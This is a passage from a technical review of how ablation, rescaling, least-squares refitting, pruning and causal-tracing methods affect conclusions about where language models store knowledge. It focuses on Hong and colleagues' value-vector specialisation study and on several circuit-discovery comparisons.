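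The paper's larger improvements combine compensation with a second change, choosing the layers one at a time and reassessing the model after each deletion. With one selection rule and five layers deleted, the average perplexity over three text collections fell from 512.78 to 16.34, but the procedures with and without these changes may delete different layers. In the one comparison that separates the two changes, they helped about equally. Compensation alone lowered average perplexity from 58.43 to 37.39, reassessment alone lowered it to 38.37, and both together lowered it to 27.16.

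The combined method did not always help. With five layers chosen by their effect on perplexity, Qwen3-8B kept 91.98 per cent of its question-answering score without the method and 89.22 per cent with it, although Chen and colleagues describe gains for every selection rule on that model. Under another selection rule, the method raised LLaMA-3-8B's overall accuracy on a test of academic knowledge from 57.64 to 58.98 per cent, but lowered its score on humanities questions from 53.92 to 52.09.

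A constant factor preserves magnitude only on average. If a layer lengthens the residual stream by 10 per cent on half of all tokens and by 30 per cent on the other half, a factor of 1.2 is wrong on every token. If a mask removes only some of one layer's value vectors, the right factor would usually be closer to 1 than for a whole layer. Chen and colleagues did not test that case.

### Readjusting the survivors to reproduce the old output

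Instead of one factor for all the survivors, a researcher can choose a new value vector $\hat v_j$ for each of them so that together they reproduce the old output as closely as possible over a sample of text. This means minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big|M - \sum_{j \in K} m_j \hat v_j\Big|^2,$$

which is an ordinary least-squares problem. If $S$ is the set of removed neurons, the solution is

$$\hat v_j = v_j + \sum_{i \in S} B_{ij} v_i,$$

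where the numbers $B_{ij}$ are those that best predict each removed coefficient from the surviving ones, as $\hat m_i = \sum_{j \in K} B_{ij} m_j$. Substituting this into the layer's output gives

$$M'' = \sum_{j \in K} m_j v_j + \sum_{i \in S} \hat m_i v_i.$$

Least squares keeps all the removed value vectors by distributing them over the surviving ones. It replaces each removed coefficient with a prediction that varies with the input, whereas mean-ablation uses a constant. The output therefore retains whatever part of the removed coefficient can be predicted from the surviving ones.

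The approach is more than thirty years old. In 1992, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, which deletes one weight at a time and changes all the others to keep the network's error as low as possible. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the error with respect to the weights. When the method deletes weight $w_q$, it changes the whole set of weights by

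$$\delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\, H^{-1} e_q, \qquad L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}},$$

where $e_q$ is the unit vector for that weight and $L_q$ is the predicted increase in error. The method deletes the weight with the smallest $L_q$. A low value means that the other weights can make up for the loss, which is not the same as saying that the trained network makes no use of the weight.

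In their smallest example, Hassibi and Stork trained a network with nine weights to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted one weight, adjusted the other eight and returned the network to zero error without retraining. Two rival methods deleted different weights, and even retraining could not then bring the error back to zero. The result shows that the network can do without the deleted weight once the others have changed, but the final error does not show what that weight did before they changed.

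*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) made the method fast enough for models with 175 billion parameters. It prunes one layer at a time, aiming to preserve that layer's output rather than the error of the whole network. The matrix $H$ then depends only on the layer's inputs, and the formula is exact because the squared difference in output is a quadratic function of the weights. SparseGPT deletes individual weights, so each row of a matrix loses different entries, and an exact solution would need a separate matrix inversion for each row. Its main contribution is an approximation that lets the rows share these computations. Removing a whole value vector deletes the same entry from every row, so one inversion would be enough for all rows. *Efficient and Robust Machine Learning for Real-World Systems* (Pernkopf, Roth and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier method of this kind, which removes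 whole neurons and then adjusts the outgoing weights of the others to minimise the change in the next layer's activations.

Adjusting the surviving weights can greatly reduce the damage from deletion. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model from Meta's OPT family, deleting the smaller half of the weights in each layer raised perplexity from 14.62 to about 17,000. AdaPrune, an older method that also deletes the smallest weights but then refits the rest, raised it only to 32.52. Frantar and Alistarh's method raised it to 17.46, partly because it chose better weights to delete. In the 175-billion-parameter model, their method removed half the weights and left average accuracy on five tasks at 70.52 per cent. The intact model scored 70.29 per cent, and plain deletion of the smallest weights reduced this to 31.10 per cent.

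A perplexity of 17,000 does not safely support the usual masking inference that the deleted half of the weights held almost everything the smaller model knew, because plain deletion disturbs the mean and scale of every layer's output. Nor is it safe to infer from the refitted model that those weights held rather little, since refitting can rebuild the lost signal from the surviving weights.

A case with two neurons shows how complete the rebuilding can be. Suppose neuron 1 writes $(1,0,0)$ and is the only one in its layer that promotes answer A. Neuron 2 writes $(0,0,1)$, which is irrelevant to both answers. On prompts about a certain composer their coefficients are 2 and 1, and on all other prompts both are zero. The layer therefore writes $(2,0,1)$ on the composer prompts. Zeroing neuron 1 leaves $(0,0,1)$, and the evidence for A is gone. Least squares notices that the first coefficient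 is always twice the second, and changes neuron 2's value vector to

$$(0,0,1) + 2\,(1,0,0) = (2,0,1).$$

The layer's output is unchanged on every prompt. A researcher who used this rule would conclude that the model does not depend on neuron 1, even though neuron 1 supplied all of the layer's evidence for A in the intact model.

The refit usually rebuilds only part of the removed contribution, because the correlation is imperfect. If the two coefficients had a correlation of 0.9 (measured without subtracting their means), the refit would recover 81 per cent of the contribution's mean square. Refitting can also add a false signal. If neuron 2 fired alone on a new prompt, the refitted layer would write evidence for A that the intact layer would not. This error would not appear in a sample of text where the two neurons always fire together.

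Pruning research still uses least-squares readjustment. *SpenseGPT* (2026) gives the same objective and update rule when describing pruning for faster inference. *OPTIMA* (2025) refits the surviving weights by quadratic programming, which improved average accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of model and mask at 50 per cent sparsity. Accuracy and perplexity sometimes disagreed. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using the mask from Frantar and Alistarh's method, the refit raised average accuracy from 51.24 to 51.60 per cent but worsened perplexity from 234.68 to 241.09.

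### Keeping performance and explaining its loss

The goal of pruning is to keep a model's performance with fewer parts, so any rule that does this is a good one, whether the surviving vectors already held the information or acquired it in the refit. That distinction is essential for localisation, which aims to attribute a loss of performance to the removed parts. The better least squares repairs the model, the less we can learn from the repaired model about what the intact one relied on.

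The simpler rules have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose two neurons each write $(1,0,0)$, so that each supplies half of a layer's evidence for A. Zeroing one and doubling the other restores the original output exactly. This shows that the surviving neuron could supply the answer at the right strength once rescaled, but not that the removed neuron contributed nothing, since it supplied half the evidence.

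When rescaling fails to restore an answer, the information may have been lost with the removed vectors, or the scaling factor may have been wrong. The factor was wrong for the recurrent networks, which kept 69 per cent of their performance under plain deletion but 8 per cent after a correction meant to help them.

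## Could a change of scale explain a result obtained by masking value vectors?

Hong and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) masked value vectors by setting them to zero, without rescaling the rest, to compare how 20 openly available language models store knowledge. They concluded that stronger models are more specialised, meaning that each value vector tends to hold related pieces of knowledge. Their main evidence is that masking a concept's vectors harms a strong model's answers about that concept more than its other answers. This result is a difference between two scores, so only some effects of a change in scale cancel out.

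### Masking one concept at a time

The test set, SpecWiki, has ten questions on each of 525 concepts, Hong and colleagues' term for the subjects of Wikipedia articles. The concepts include popular ones such as *The Lord of the Rings*, whose article had 177,540 views a month, and less popular ones such as the singer Maluma, with 2,252. The researchers checked 524 of the questions by hand and judged 522 simple and reasonable.

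Models answer in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the model sees three worked examples and then chooses among four options. In the open-ended format, it sees no examples and writes an answer of up to 150 tokens.

To find a concept's vectors, the researchers run the model on the ten questions about it and on 50 unrelated questions, and average each neuron's coefficient over each set. If these averages are $\bar m_j^{C}$ for the concept and $\bar m_j^{U}$ for the unrelated questions, they rank the neurons by

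$$d_j = |\bar m_j^{C} - \bar m_j^{U}|.$$

In every layer after the fifth, they zero the coefficients of the neurons with the largest differences, ranging from the top 10 per cent to the top 50 per cent. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons each, so even a 10 per cent mask removes about 30,000 value vectors.

The masked model then answers both sets of questions. Let $C'$ be its score on the concept questions, $U'$ its score on the unrelated ones, and $A$ the score before masking. The parameter specialisation score is

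$$\frac{|U' - C'|}{A}.$$

For example, if a model scores 80 per cent before masking, and afterwards 50 per cent on the concept and 66 per cent on everything else, its specialisation score is $0.16/0.8 = 0.2$.

With ten questions per concept and a true accuracy of 60 per cent, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 15 points. If the researchers took the absolute value separately for each concept, even a model with no specialisation would score about 0.2. Several published scores are far below that, so the researchers presumably average over concepts first.

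### The published results

Across the 20 models, the specialisation score correlates strongly with accuracy on SpecWiki, with a Pearson correlation of 0.92 and a Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, of 0.93. The five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 show the same trend within one design. The last column of the table multiplies the two columns before it to estimate the gap between the scores after masking.

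| Qwen1.5 model, parameters | Multiple-choice accuracy | Specialisation score | Approximate gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.61 | 0.019 | 1 |
| 1.8 billion | 0.61 | 0.044 | 3 |
| 4 billion | 0.73 | 0.075 | 5 |
| 7 billion | 0.75 | 0.121 | 9 |
| 14 billion | 0.82 | 0.184 | 15 |

Even in the largest Qwen1.5 model, masking a concept's vectors lowers performance on that concept by only about 15 points more than on unrelated questions. The two smallest models have equal accuracy but different specialisation scores, so in this pair the score varies with size rather than accuracy. The reported uncertainties (0.01 and 0.02) leave some doubt about this.

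Hong and colleagues also measured the gap as they masked more vectors, in eight models from the LLaMA, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. The gap widened as the share of vectors masked rose from about 5 per cent to about 20 per cent, then shrank to zero as the share rose further. They infer that the highest-ranked vectors are specific to the concept and that lower-ranked ones hold a mixture of knowledge.

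The rise supports their interpretation better than the fall does. A model that guesses among four options gets 25 per cent right, and one too damaged to name an option scores zero. Once a mask has pushed both scores down to one of these levels, the gap between them closes regardless of what the additional vectors contained.

### Which losses cancel

Suppose that a mask costs a model $K$ points through lost knowledge and $D$ points through the disturbance to the mean and scale of its layers' outputs. With subscripts for the two sets of questions, the scores after masking are

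$$C' = A_C - K_C - D_C, \qquad U' = A_U - K_U - D_U,$$

and the gap between them is

$$U' - C' = (A_U - A_C) + (K_C - K_U) + (D_C - D_U).$$

If the unrelated questions come from the other concepts, the two starting scores should be nearly equal on average, so the first term is close to zero. The second term is the effect the researchers want to measure. If the disturbance lowers the scores on both sets by the same number of points, the subtraction cancels it and the third term is zero.

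This is a strength of the design, because a researcher who looked only at the fall in the concept score would count all the general damage as lost knowledge. If the disturbance lowers the scores on both sets by 10 points and lost knowledge lowers the concept score by a further 15, the gap between the two falls is 15 points, which is the effect of the lost knowledge alone.

But the gap is also 15 points if a disturbance takes 20 points off the concept questions and 10 off the others, and lost knowledge takes another 5 off the concept questions. We therefore can't use the specialisation score to tell these cases apart.

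An equal disturbance can also cause unequal losses. Suppose the right answer to each question leads the next-best answer by 3 logits. The mask removes 2 logits of evidence from the concept question and none from the unrelated one, and the change of scale reduces both leads by 1.5 logits. The model gets the concept question wrong by 0.5 logits, while the right answer to the unrelated question still leads by 1.5. Neither the lost evidence nor the change of scale alone would have caused the error, but the specialisation score counts it entirely as lost knowledge. Splitting the damage into $K$ and $D$ is therefore only an approximation.

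General damage can also hide specialisation. Suppose two models both start at 80 per cent accuracy, and masking would lower each model's score on the masked concept by 15 points more than its score on unrelated questions if there were room to fall. In the first model, general damage lowers all scores by 5 points, so the full gap appears and the specialisation score is 0.19. In the second, it lowers them by 50 points, which leaves the unrelated score at 30 per cent. The concept score can then fall only to about 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, so the gap is 5 points and the specialisation score is 0.06. The more general damage masking does, the less specialised a model can appear. If masking does less general damage to stronger models, this would produce some of the correlation between specialisation and accuracy.

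### Why concept questions may be disturbed more

The ranking rule selects neurons whose average coefficients differ between the two sets of questions, so the same mask probably removes vectors of different lengths on the two sets. Suppose every selected neuron averages 1 on the unrelated questions, while on the concept questions half of them average 2 and the other half 0. Each neuron's average then differs by 1 between the sets, and the group's average coefficient is 1 on both. But the mean of the squared averages is 1 on the unrelated questions and 2 on the concept questions. If the value vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, and each coefficient stays at its average, the removed vector is $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) times as long on the concept questions.

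Suppose the residual stream has length 10 before the removal, and the removed vector points in the same direction, with length 1 on the unrelated questions and 1.41 on the concept questions. The next normaliser would then enlarge what remains by 11 per cent on the unrelated questions and 16 per cent on the concept questions. It is unclear whether a difference of that size would turn any of the model's correct answers into wrong ones.

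The bias could also run the other way. The rule uses the absolute difference, so it selects neurons that are active on the unrelated questions and silent on the concept questions just as readily. A mask made mostly of these neurons would remove more from the unrelated questions than from the concept questions. Hong and colleagues do not report the length of what each mask removes, so the direction and size of the bias are unknown.

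The small number of questions adds to the difficulty. Consider a neuron that responds to this concept no differently than to any other, and whose coefficient varies from question to question with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Its average over ten questions and its average over 50 others will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{50}} \approx 0.35\,\sigma.$$

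If every neuron in a layer behaved like this, with normally distributed coefficients and the same $\sigma$, the top 10 per cent would all have differences above $0.57\,\sigma$. These differences would probably not persist on new questions about the concept. But Hong and colleagues score the model on the same ten questions they used to choose the vectors, so accidents of wording affect both which vectors they remove and how much the removal appears to matter. Where $\sigma$ varies from neuron to neuron, the rule also favours neurons with highly variable coefficients. Such neurons can write long vectors, so a mask chosen this way may disturb the scale more than a random mask of the same size.

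The researchers collect coefficients with a plain question-and-answer prompt, but score the model partly on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) presents evidence from three models that a model can encode the same fact separately for different tasks. A model that fails on one format may therefore still hold the fact and be able to use it in another. This is less of a concern for the specialisation results, because the open-ended questions gave a similar pattern across the 20 models.

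A change in the final divisor is unlikely to cause the gap. In a model that uses RMSNorm without a bias, such a change does not affect which token ranks highest, so if the model always writes the top-ranked token, its whole answer stays the same in either format. A change of scale would therefore have to act through normalisers earlier in the model. It could do so at many points, because the masks cover every layer after the fifth. But nobody has measured the size of this effect for masks of this kind, so the argument so far shows only that a change of scale could contribute to the gap.

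Hong and colleagues do not report a version of the masking experiment that would show whether a change of scale explains the result, such as one that rescales the unmasked value vectors, uses mean values instead of zeros, or applies a matched random mask.

### Comparing models with one another

The 20 models compared differ in ways unrelated to where knowledge is stored. MLP layers supply a larger share of the residual stream in some models than in others, so masking 20 per cent of the value vectors can remove very different fractions of the stream. Leaving the first five layers intact also protects a larger fraction of a shallow model than of a deep one. The mask covers 19 of 24 layers (79 per cent) in one model and 35 of 40 (88 per cent) in another. In Gemma 2, a normaliser at the output of each MLP layer enlarges what the mask leaves.

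Comparing models within a family removes some of these differences. The two-billion- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 both have the exit normaliser, so its presence cannot explain why the score rises from 0.057 in the smaller model to 0.138 in the larger one. The two versions still differ in depth and width.

Dividing by the original accuracy doesn't fully correct for the larger drop possible in a more accurate model. If damage can lower the concept score only to 25 per cent, a model that starts at 61 per cent can reach a specialisation score of at most 0.59, while one that starts at 82 per cent can reach 0.70. That difference is small compared with the nearly tenfold increase across the Qwen1.5 family, so most of the increase must have another cause.

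Hong and colleagues also traced specialisation through the training of a single model, OLMo 2 7B, at ten saved stages, which holds the architecture constant. Up to step 210,000, both accuracy and specialisation were close to zero. Accuracy then began to rise, but specialisation stayed below 0.1 until after step 510,000, then grew alongside a larger gain in accuracy. We can learn little from the earliest stages, because accuracy near zero on a four-option test suggests that the model was not yet giving answers in the expected form. The later rise is more informative, but training also changes the lengths of the value vectors, which could change the scale effect of a mask.

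Comparing concepts by popularity is least affected by differences between models, because each comparison uses one trained model with the same weights and normalisers throughout. In LLaMA2-7B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, specialisation falls as concepts become less popular. The researchers use popularity as a proxy for how often a concept appears in training text, and the two have a rank correlation of 0.814 in the Pile. A difference in architecture cannot produce the fall in specialisation. The fall could still come partly from lower accuracy on less popular concepts, which leaves less accuracy for masking to remove, or from a larger contrast in coefficients on popular ones.

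That last possibility is close to what the researchers believe. If familiar concepts activate a more distinct group of neurons, then the model is specialised in one sense, because different subjects activate different neurons. But the masking experiment is meant to show that the value vectors of those neurons contain the facts. A neuron might fire whenever a composer's name appears and help later layers handle the topic without promoting the composer's birthplace. Removing it could lower the score on questions about the composer by changing the scale, even though its value vector never held the answers.

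### The gain on unrelated questions

When the mask covered only 5 to 10 per cent of the vectors, the models did better on unrelated questions than before masking. Hong and colleagues had not expected this, and report that it held across various models. They suggest that the masked vectors had been adding irrelevant information to the residual stream, which interfered with the models' use of other knowledge.

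A change of scale could also explain the result. If the mask reduces the norm of the residual stream, the next normaliser scales up everything that remains, including the evidence for the right answer to an unrelated question. Later neurons may then respond more strongly to that evidence. Rushing and Nanda found a related case in Pythia, where removing a head sometimes raised the correct logit, but the final normaliser caused that effect. A gain in accuracy on SpecWiki would probably have to come from earlier normalisers.

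Both explanations may be partly right, but Hong and colleagues did not test them against each other. If the change of scale explains the gain, masking other vectors that change the divisors by the same amount should produce a similar gain, whereas under the interference explanation the gain should depend on which vectors the mask removes.

Whatever its cause, the gain limits how much general damage zeroing could have done. A mask that badly disrupted every computation would lower the score on unrelated questions, but at 5 to 10 per cent that score rose. In the models that showed the gain, a large loss common to both sets of questions therefore can't explain the gap between them at these small masks. Zeroing could still have caused a disturbance that mainly affects the concept questions.

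### Evidence from unlearning and fine-tuning

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), an earlier project that Hong worked on, supports the idea that particular vectors can hold particular concepts. It identified vectors for hundreds of concepts in two language models to test methods meant to make a model forget. Most of those methods hardly changed the vectors, but ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge. A change of scale is a less likely explanation when an ablation targets a few vectors than when a mask covers a tenth or more of every later layer. These findings don't show that the much larger SpecWiki masks consist of such vectors.

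Hong and colleagues also offer evidence that does not depend on masking. They trained LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B further on ten popular concepts, using the ten most popular Google search results for each concept. Only MLP vectors could change during this training, and which ones could change differed between versions of the models. They then tested the models on the ten concepts. The table gives accuracy in both formats, and the specialisation score for Qwen.

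| Vectors trained | LLaMA2, multiple choice | LLaMA2, open-ended | Qwen2, multiple choice | Qwen2, open-ended | Qwen2, specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.124 |
| All | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.110 |
| A highly active subset | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.133 |
| All except that subset | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.114 |
| A random subset of equal size | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.122 |

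Training only the highly active vectors gave the best accuracy in both models and both formats. It also reduced the variation in meaning among a model's answers to the same question, which the researchers treat as a sign of less invented content. These accuracies come from models with no vectors removed, so a change of scale caused by masking cannot explain them.

The random subset controls for the number of vectors trained, but the masking experiment has no such control because the researchers zeroed no random vectors. Even for training, the random subset does not rule out an effect of activation strength. If training changes a value vector by $\delta$, the layer's output changes by $m_j\delta$, so the same change has more effect when the neuron is strongly active than when it is nearly silent. The active subset could therefore have an advantage over a random one even if it had held no facts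 about the concept beforehand.

This explanation does not account for the comparison with training all the vectors, since that also trains the active ones. Both models scored 4 points higher on multiple-choice questions when only the active vectors were trained. The researchers attribute this to less interference from irrelevant information, but training fewer parameters may simply have made the models less likely to overfit a small collection of text. The test also has only 100 questions (ten for each of ten concepts), so 4 points corresponds to four answers, and the reported spreads in multiple-choice accuracy are between 0.1 and 0.3.

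The experiment therefore gives modest evidence that highly active vectors are a good place to add knowledge about a concept. But the study still relies on masking for its claim about where the original model stored its existing knowledge.

The specialisation scores in the last column also come from masking, so a change of scale could affect them too. Training may lengthen the vectors it changes, and zeroing longer vectors removes more from the residual stream. We should also expect some increase in specialisation when all the new knowledge has to go into the active subset, because masking then removes many of the vectors that hold it. In Qwen2-7B, training all the vectors raised accuracy in both formats while the specialisation score fell from 0.124 to 0.110. The fall may be noise, since the reported spread is about 0.03, but it doesn't support the claim that models use their knowledge better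 because it is more specialised.

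## Do conclusions about location change with the masking method?

Whether the location changes depends mainly on how the researchers found it. Some choose the parts of the model by another method, such as a statistical test, and use ablation only to check the choice. A different replacement value can then change the size of the effect but not the location. Others use ablation to choose the parts, so they may choose different ones if they change the replacement value.

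Most studies that compare methods are about grammar or short artificial tasks, and only a few are about stored facts. They vary the replacement value or how they corrupt the input, and none of those discussed here rescales the surviving vectors.

### Checking a fixed set of units

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for the units that seven language models use for 67 English grammatical patterns, such as subject-verb agreement. Each unit is a single coordinate of the residual stream after a layer, not an MLP neuron. For each pattern, they had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They used half of the pairs to pick the 1 per cent of units whose activations differed most in size between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, according to a t-test. They then zeroed these units and measured,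 on the other half, how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for a random 1 per cent of units. Replacing the selected units' activations with a mean instead lowered accuracy by 7.88 points. The drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2.

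The high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the mean in those five models was only about 0.0001 or less, so setting units to the mean was almost the same as setting them to zero. The mean may be this small partly because Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe averaging over all units in all layers, where positive and negative activations can cancel. Mean-ablation usually gives each unit its own average, which could be much further from zero. GPT-2 had the lowest correlation, and its means often differed from zero.

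The random control changed far more than the main result. Replacing random units with the mean lowered the score by 5.82 points, so the selected units' margin over random ones shrank from 5.93 points to 2.06, about a third of its earlier size. If the control barely changed in the five models with means near zero, GPT-2 and Gemma must account for nearly all of the increase in the control's effect, at about 14.5 points each on average.

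A correlation between two sets of drops can't reveal a problem involving the control. Drops of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with drops of 4, 8 and 12, whatever the control results are.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* is closer to masking value vectors because it includes MLP neurons. It studies circuits, the sets of parts a model relies on for a task, in five models and on six tasks that range from addition to school science questions. Two gradient methods, EAP-IG and RelP, estimated how much the answer to each of 1,000 prompts would change if a part took its value from an altered prompt. The researchers kept the top 10 per cent of parts for each prompt and defined a task's circuit as the parts kept for at least half of the prompts.

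They then zeroed each circuit and tested the model on 200 other prompts. To measure necessity, they take the accuracy lost, subtract the loss from zeroing a random set of the same size and make-up, and divide by the model's original accuracy. Their specificity gap is how many more points a task loses when they remove its own circuit than when they remove another task's. In an appendix, they repeat the tests using mean activations instead of zeros, with a separate mean for each token position.

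| Parts and search method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Whether masked components are replaced with zeros or means, neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, while circuits of heads and whole MLP layers mostly are not. But the size of the neuron result depends on the replacement value. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gap for EAP-IG neurons grew from 19.9 points with zeros to 32.2 with means.

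If zeroing did more general damage, it would produce smaller gaps, because it would lower accuracy on a task whichever circuit the researchers removed. The choice of means could also explain the difference. They came from altered prompts for the task under test, so they preserved information about that task's format even when the removed circuit belonged to another task.

The choice of search method had a much larger effect on location. For the same task, only 16 per cent of the neurons that either method selected were selected by both. For heads and MLP layers the overlap was 23 per cent, less than the 56 per cent overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. The difference may come partly from RelP holding the normalisers' divisors constant when it computes gradients. But RelP also changes how gradients pass through attention and the activation functions, so we can't tell how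 much the normalisers contribute.

### Letting ablation choose the parts

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, used ablation to shrink GPT-2 small to the parts it needs for one task. They start at the last layer and work backwards, ablating one attention head or MLP layer at a time. If the model's predictions then differ from the original ones by less than a chosen threshold, they delete that part permanently and continue with the smaller model.

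One task was to predict the last letter of an acronym, such as the O in "CEO" after the words "Chief Executive Officer". Using mean values, the procedure removed a third of the parameters (not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back). It kept all the MLP layers but only two attention heads, and the model still answered every test prompt correctly. Using zeros, it could remove only about 20 per cent of the parameters before accuracy collapsed. Repeated runs at the same threshold also gave models of different sizes and accuracies.

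Zeroing generally kept more of the model than mean-ablation did at the same threshold. Some parts must therefore have counted as necessary under zeroing but not under mean-ablation, so the choice of method changed the identified location here. The rest of the model may have depended on the average output of these extra parts rather than on anything they computed about a particular acronym. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that zeroing pushes later components outside their normal range, which makes each deletion look more harmful. The effect can also build up, because the procedure tests each new deletion on a model that earlier deletions have already disturbed.

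The researchers also compared their mean-ablation results with the heads earlier studies identified by hand for three tasks. The shrunken models contained only 20 to 57 per cent of those heads, depending on the task and on whether the procedure could delete MLP layers, and at most 6 per cent of the other heads. One likely reason is that the earlier studies sometimes used other replacement values, and so counted heads whose output can be replaced by a constant. Another is that some of the heads contribute very little. In the acronym task, two or three of the eight identified heads account for almost all the performance.

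In trained models we don't know the correct circuit, so we can't easily tell which method is mistaken. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by studying tiny transformers that a compiler had built from short programs. One program reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are x. This calculation requires each letter's position, and one connection in the model carries only that information.

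Zeroing this connection destroys the position information, so the connection belongs to the zero-ablation circuit. Resampling it from another string changes nothing, because the position information is the same in every string, so the resampling circuit leaves it out. Earlier research had judged three resampling-based search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller's group compared them with the resampling circuit instead, all three were perfect. The disagreement was about whether finding the position is part of the task, and was not caused by a change of scale.

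The masking method can also change how components rank in a trained model. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson compared several ablation methods with a more targeted one, which replaces each component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with this targeted method was 0.590 for zeroing, about 0.83 for mean-ablation and resampling, and 0.907 for optimal ablation. A researcher who kept only the highest-ranked components could therefore choose a noticeably different set with zeroing than with the targeted method.

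Their work also shows that the circuit earlier researchers worked out by hand for this task looks poor under the older methods but fairly close to the best possible under optimal ablation. When they searched for better circuits under mean-ablation, resampling and the targeted method, they found circuits with fewer connections and 84 to 85 per cent less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent less loss.

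### Removing everything outside a circuit

A researcher can also keep the parts under study and ablate the rest of the model. If the model still answers correctly, those parts are enough for the task. This test requires far more replacement values than removing only the parts under study, so the replacement values can affect the result more.

Miller and colleagues compared mean ablation with resampling on a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all of the model's activations with their means, it got about a third of the answers right, as random guessing would. When they replaced them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it got none right, because the replacement values supplied a wrong answer. The circuit also got none right under resampling, but did much better with means.

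This does not refute the circuit's proposed location. The circuit is meant to show where the model recalls the fact, rather than every part the model needs to produce an answer. Still, someone who saw only the score of zero might conclude that the facts were stored elsewhere.

Even small changes in method greatly affected the score of the name-completion circuit. In the original test, the circuit preserved 87 per cent of the gap between the logits of the two names. When Miller's group ablated individual connections instead of whole components, at the token positions specified by the circuit, the median rose well above 100 per cent. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely around the average, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. These percentages become enormous when the intact model gives the two names nearly equal logits.

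### Tracing a fact by corrupting the question

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, one of the best-known methods for locating facts. It corrupts the input and then restores individual components, rather than removing them. The researcher first runs the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and records its activations. A second run adds random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "Eiffel Tower", so the model gives "Paris" a much lower probability. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run but restores the recorded activations of one component or a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability of "Paris" recovers, the more the restored part is assumed to contribute to recalling the fact.

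Zeroing tests whether the model needs a component, whereas causal tracing tests whether restoring a component is enough to partly recover the answer. The two can disagree without either being wrong. If two layers each carry enough evidence for "Paris", restoring either one will help, but removing either one may do little harm.

The noise also makes the embeddings longer. Its standard deviation in each coordinate is three times that of ordinary token embeddings, so its variance is nine times as large. If the embeddings average to about zero, adding the noise multiplies their mean square by ten and their length by about 3.2. The early layers' contributions at those positions are then smaller than usual relative to the residual stream.

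In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared corrupting a prompt's subject with noise and replacing it with another real subject. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts in which each prompt could serve as the corrupted version of the other. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers an average probability of 49 per cent. To make the comparison fair, Zhang and Nanda measured the gap between the same correct and incorrect answers under both kinds of corruption.

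The replacement is an ordinary subject, so its vectors have ordinary lengths. Zhang and Nanda recommend such replacements where possible and warn that noise can take a model well outside its normal range. But a replacement subject also supplies its own facts, so the test locates only what differs between the two subjects.

Li and Janson also tried an alternative to noise in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's vectors with an optimised constant. The intact model gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6 per cent. Noise lowered this to 12.3 per cent and the constant to 8.7 per cent. Let $p$ be the intact probability, $p_{\text{c}}$ the probability after corruption and $p_{\text{r}}$ the probability after restoring a component. The component's score is then

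$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,p-p_{\text{r}})]}{\mathbb{E}[p]-\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{c}}]}.$$

A component that restores nothing scores about 0 per cent, and one that restores everything scores 100 per cent. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 scored 42.6 per cent with the constant, while the highest score for any five neighbouring attention layers with noise was 20.2 per cent. The gap in probability is smaller, at roughly 9 percentage points with the constant and 4 with noise. Around layers 15 to 23, noise had the higher average score, at 7.0 per cent against 1.7 for the constant.

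The layers that appeared important at the subject's tokens also changed. When Li and Janson restored nine attention layers at a time, noise gave small positive scores across layers 0 to 30, while the constant gave high scores at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30. A researcher would conclude from the noise results that most of the model's attention layers contribute a little, but from the constant results that the contribution is concentrated in two groups of layers.

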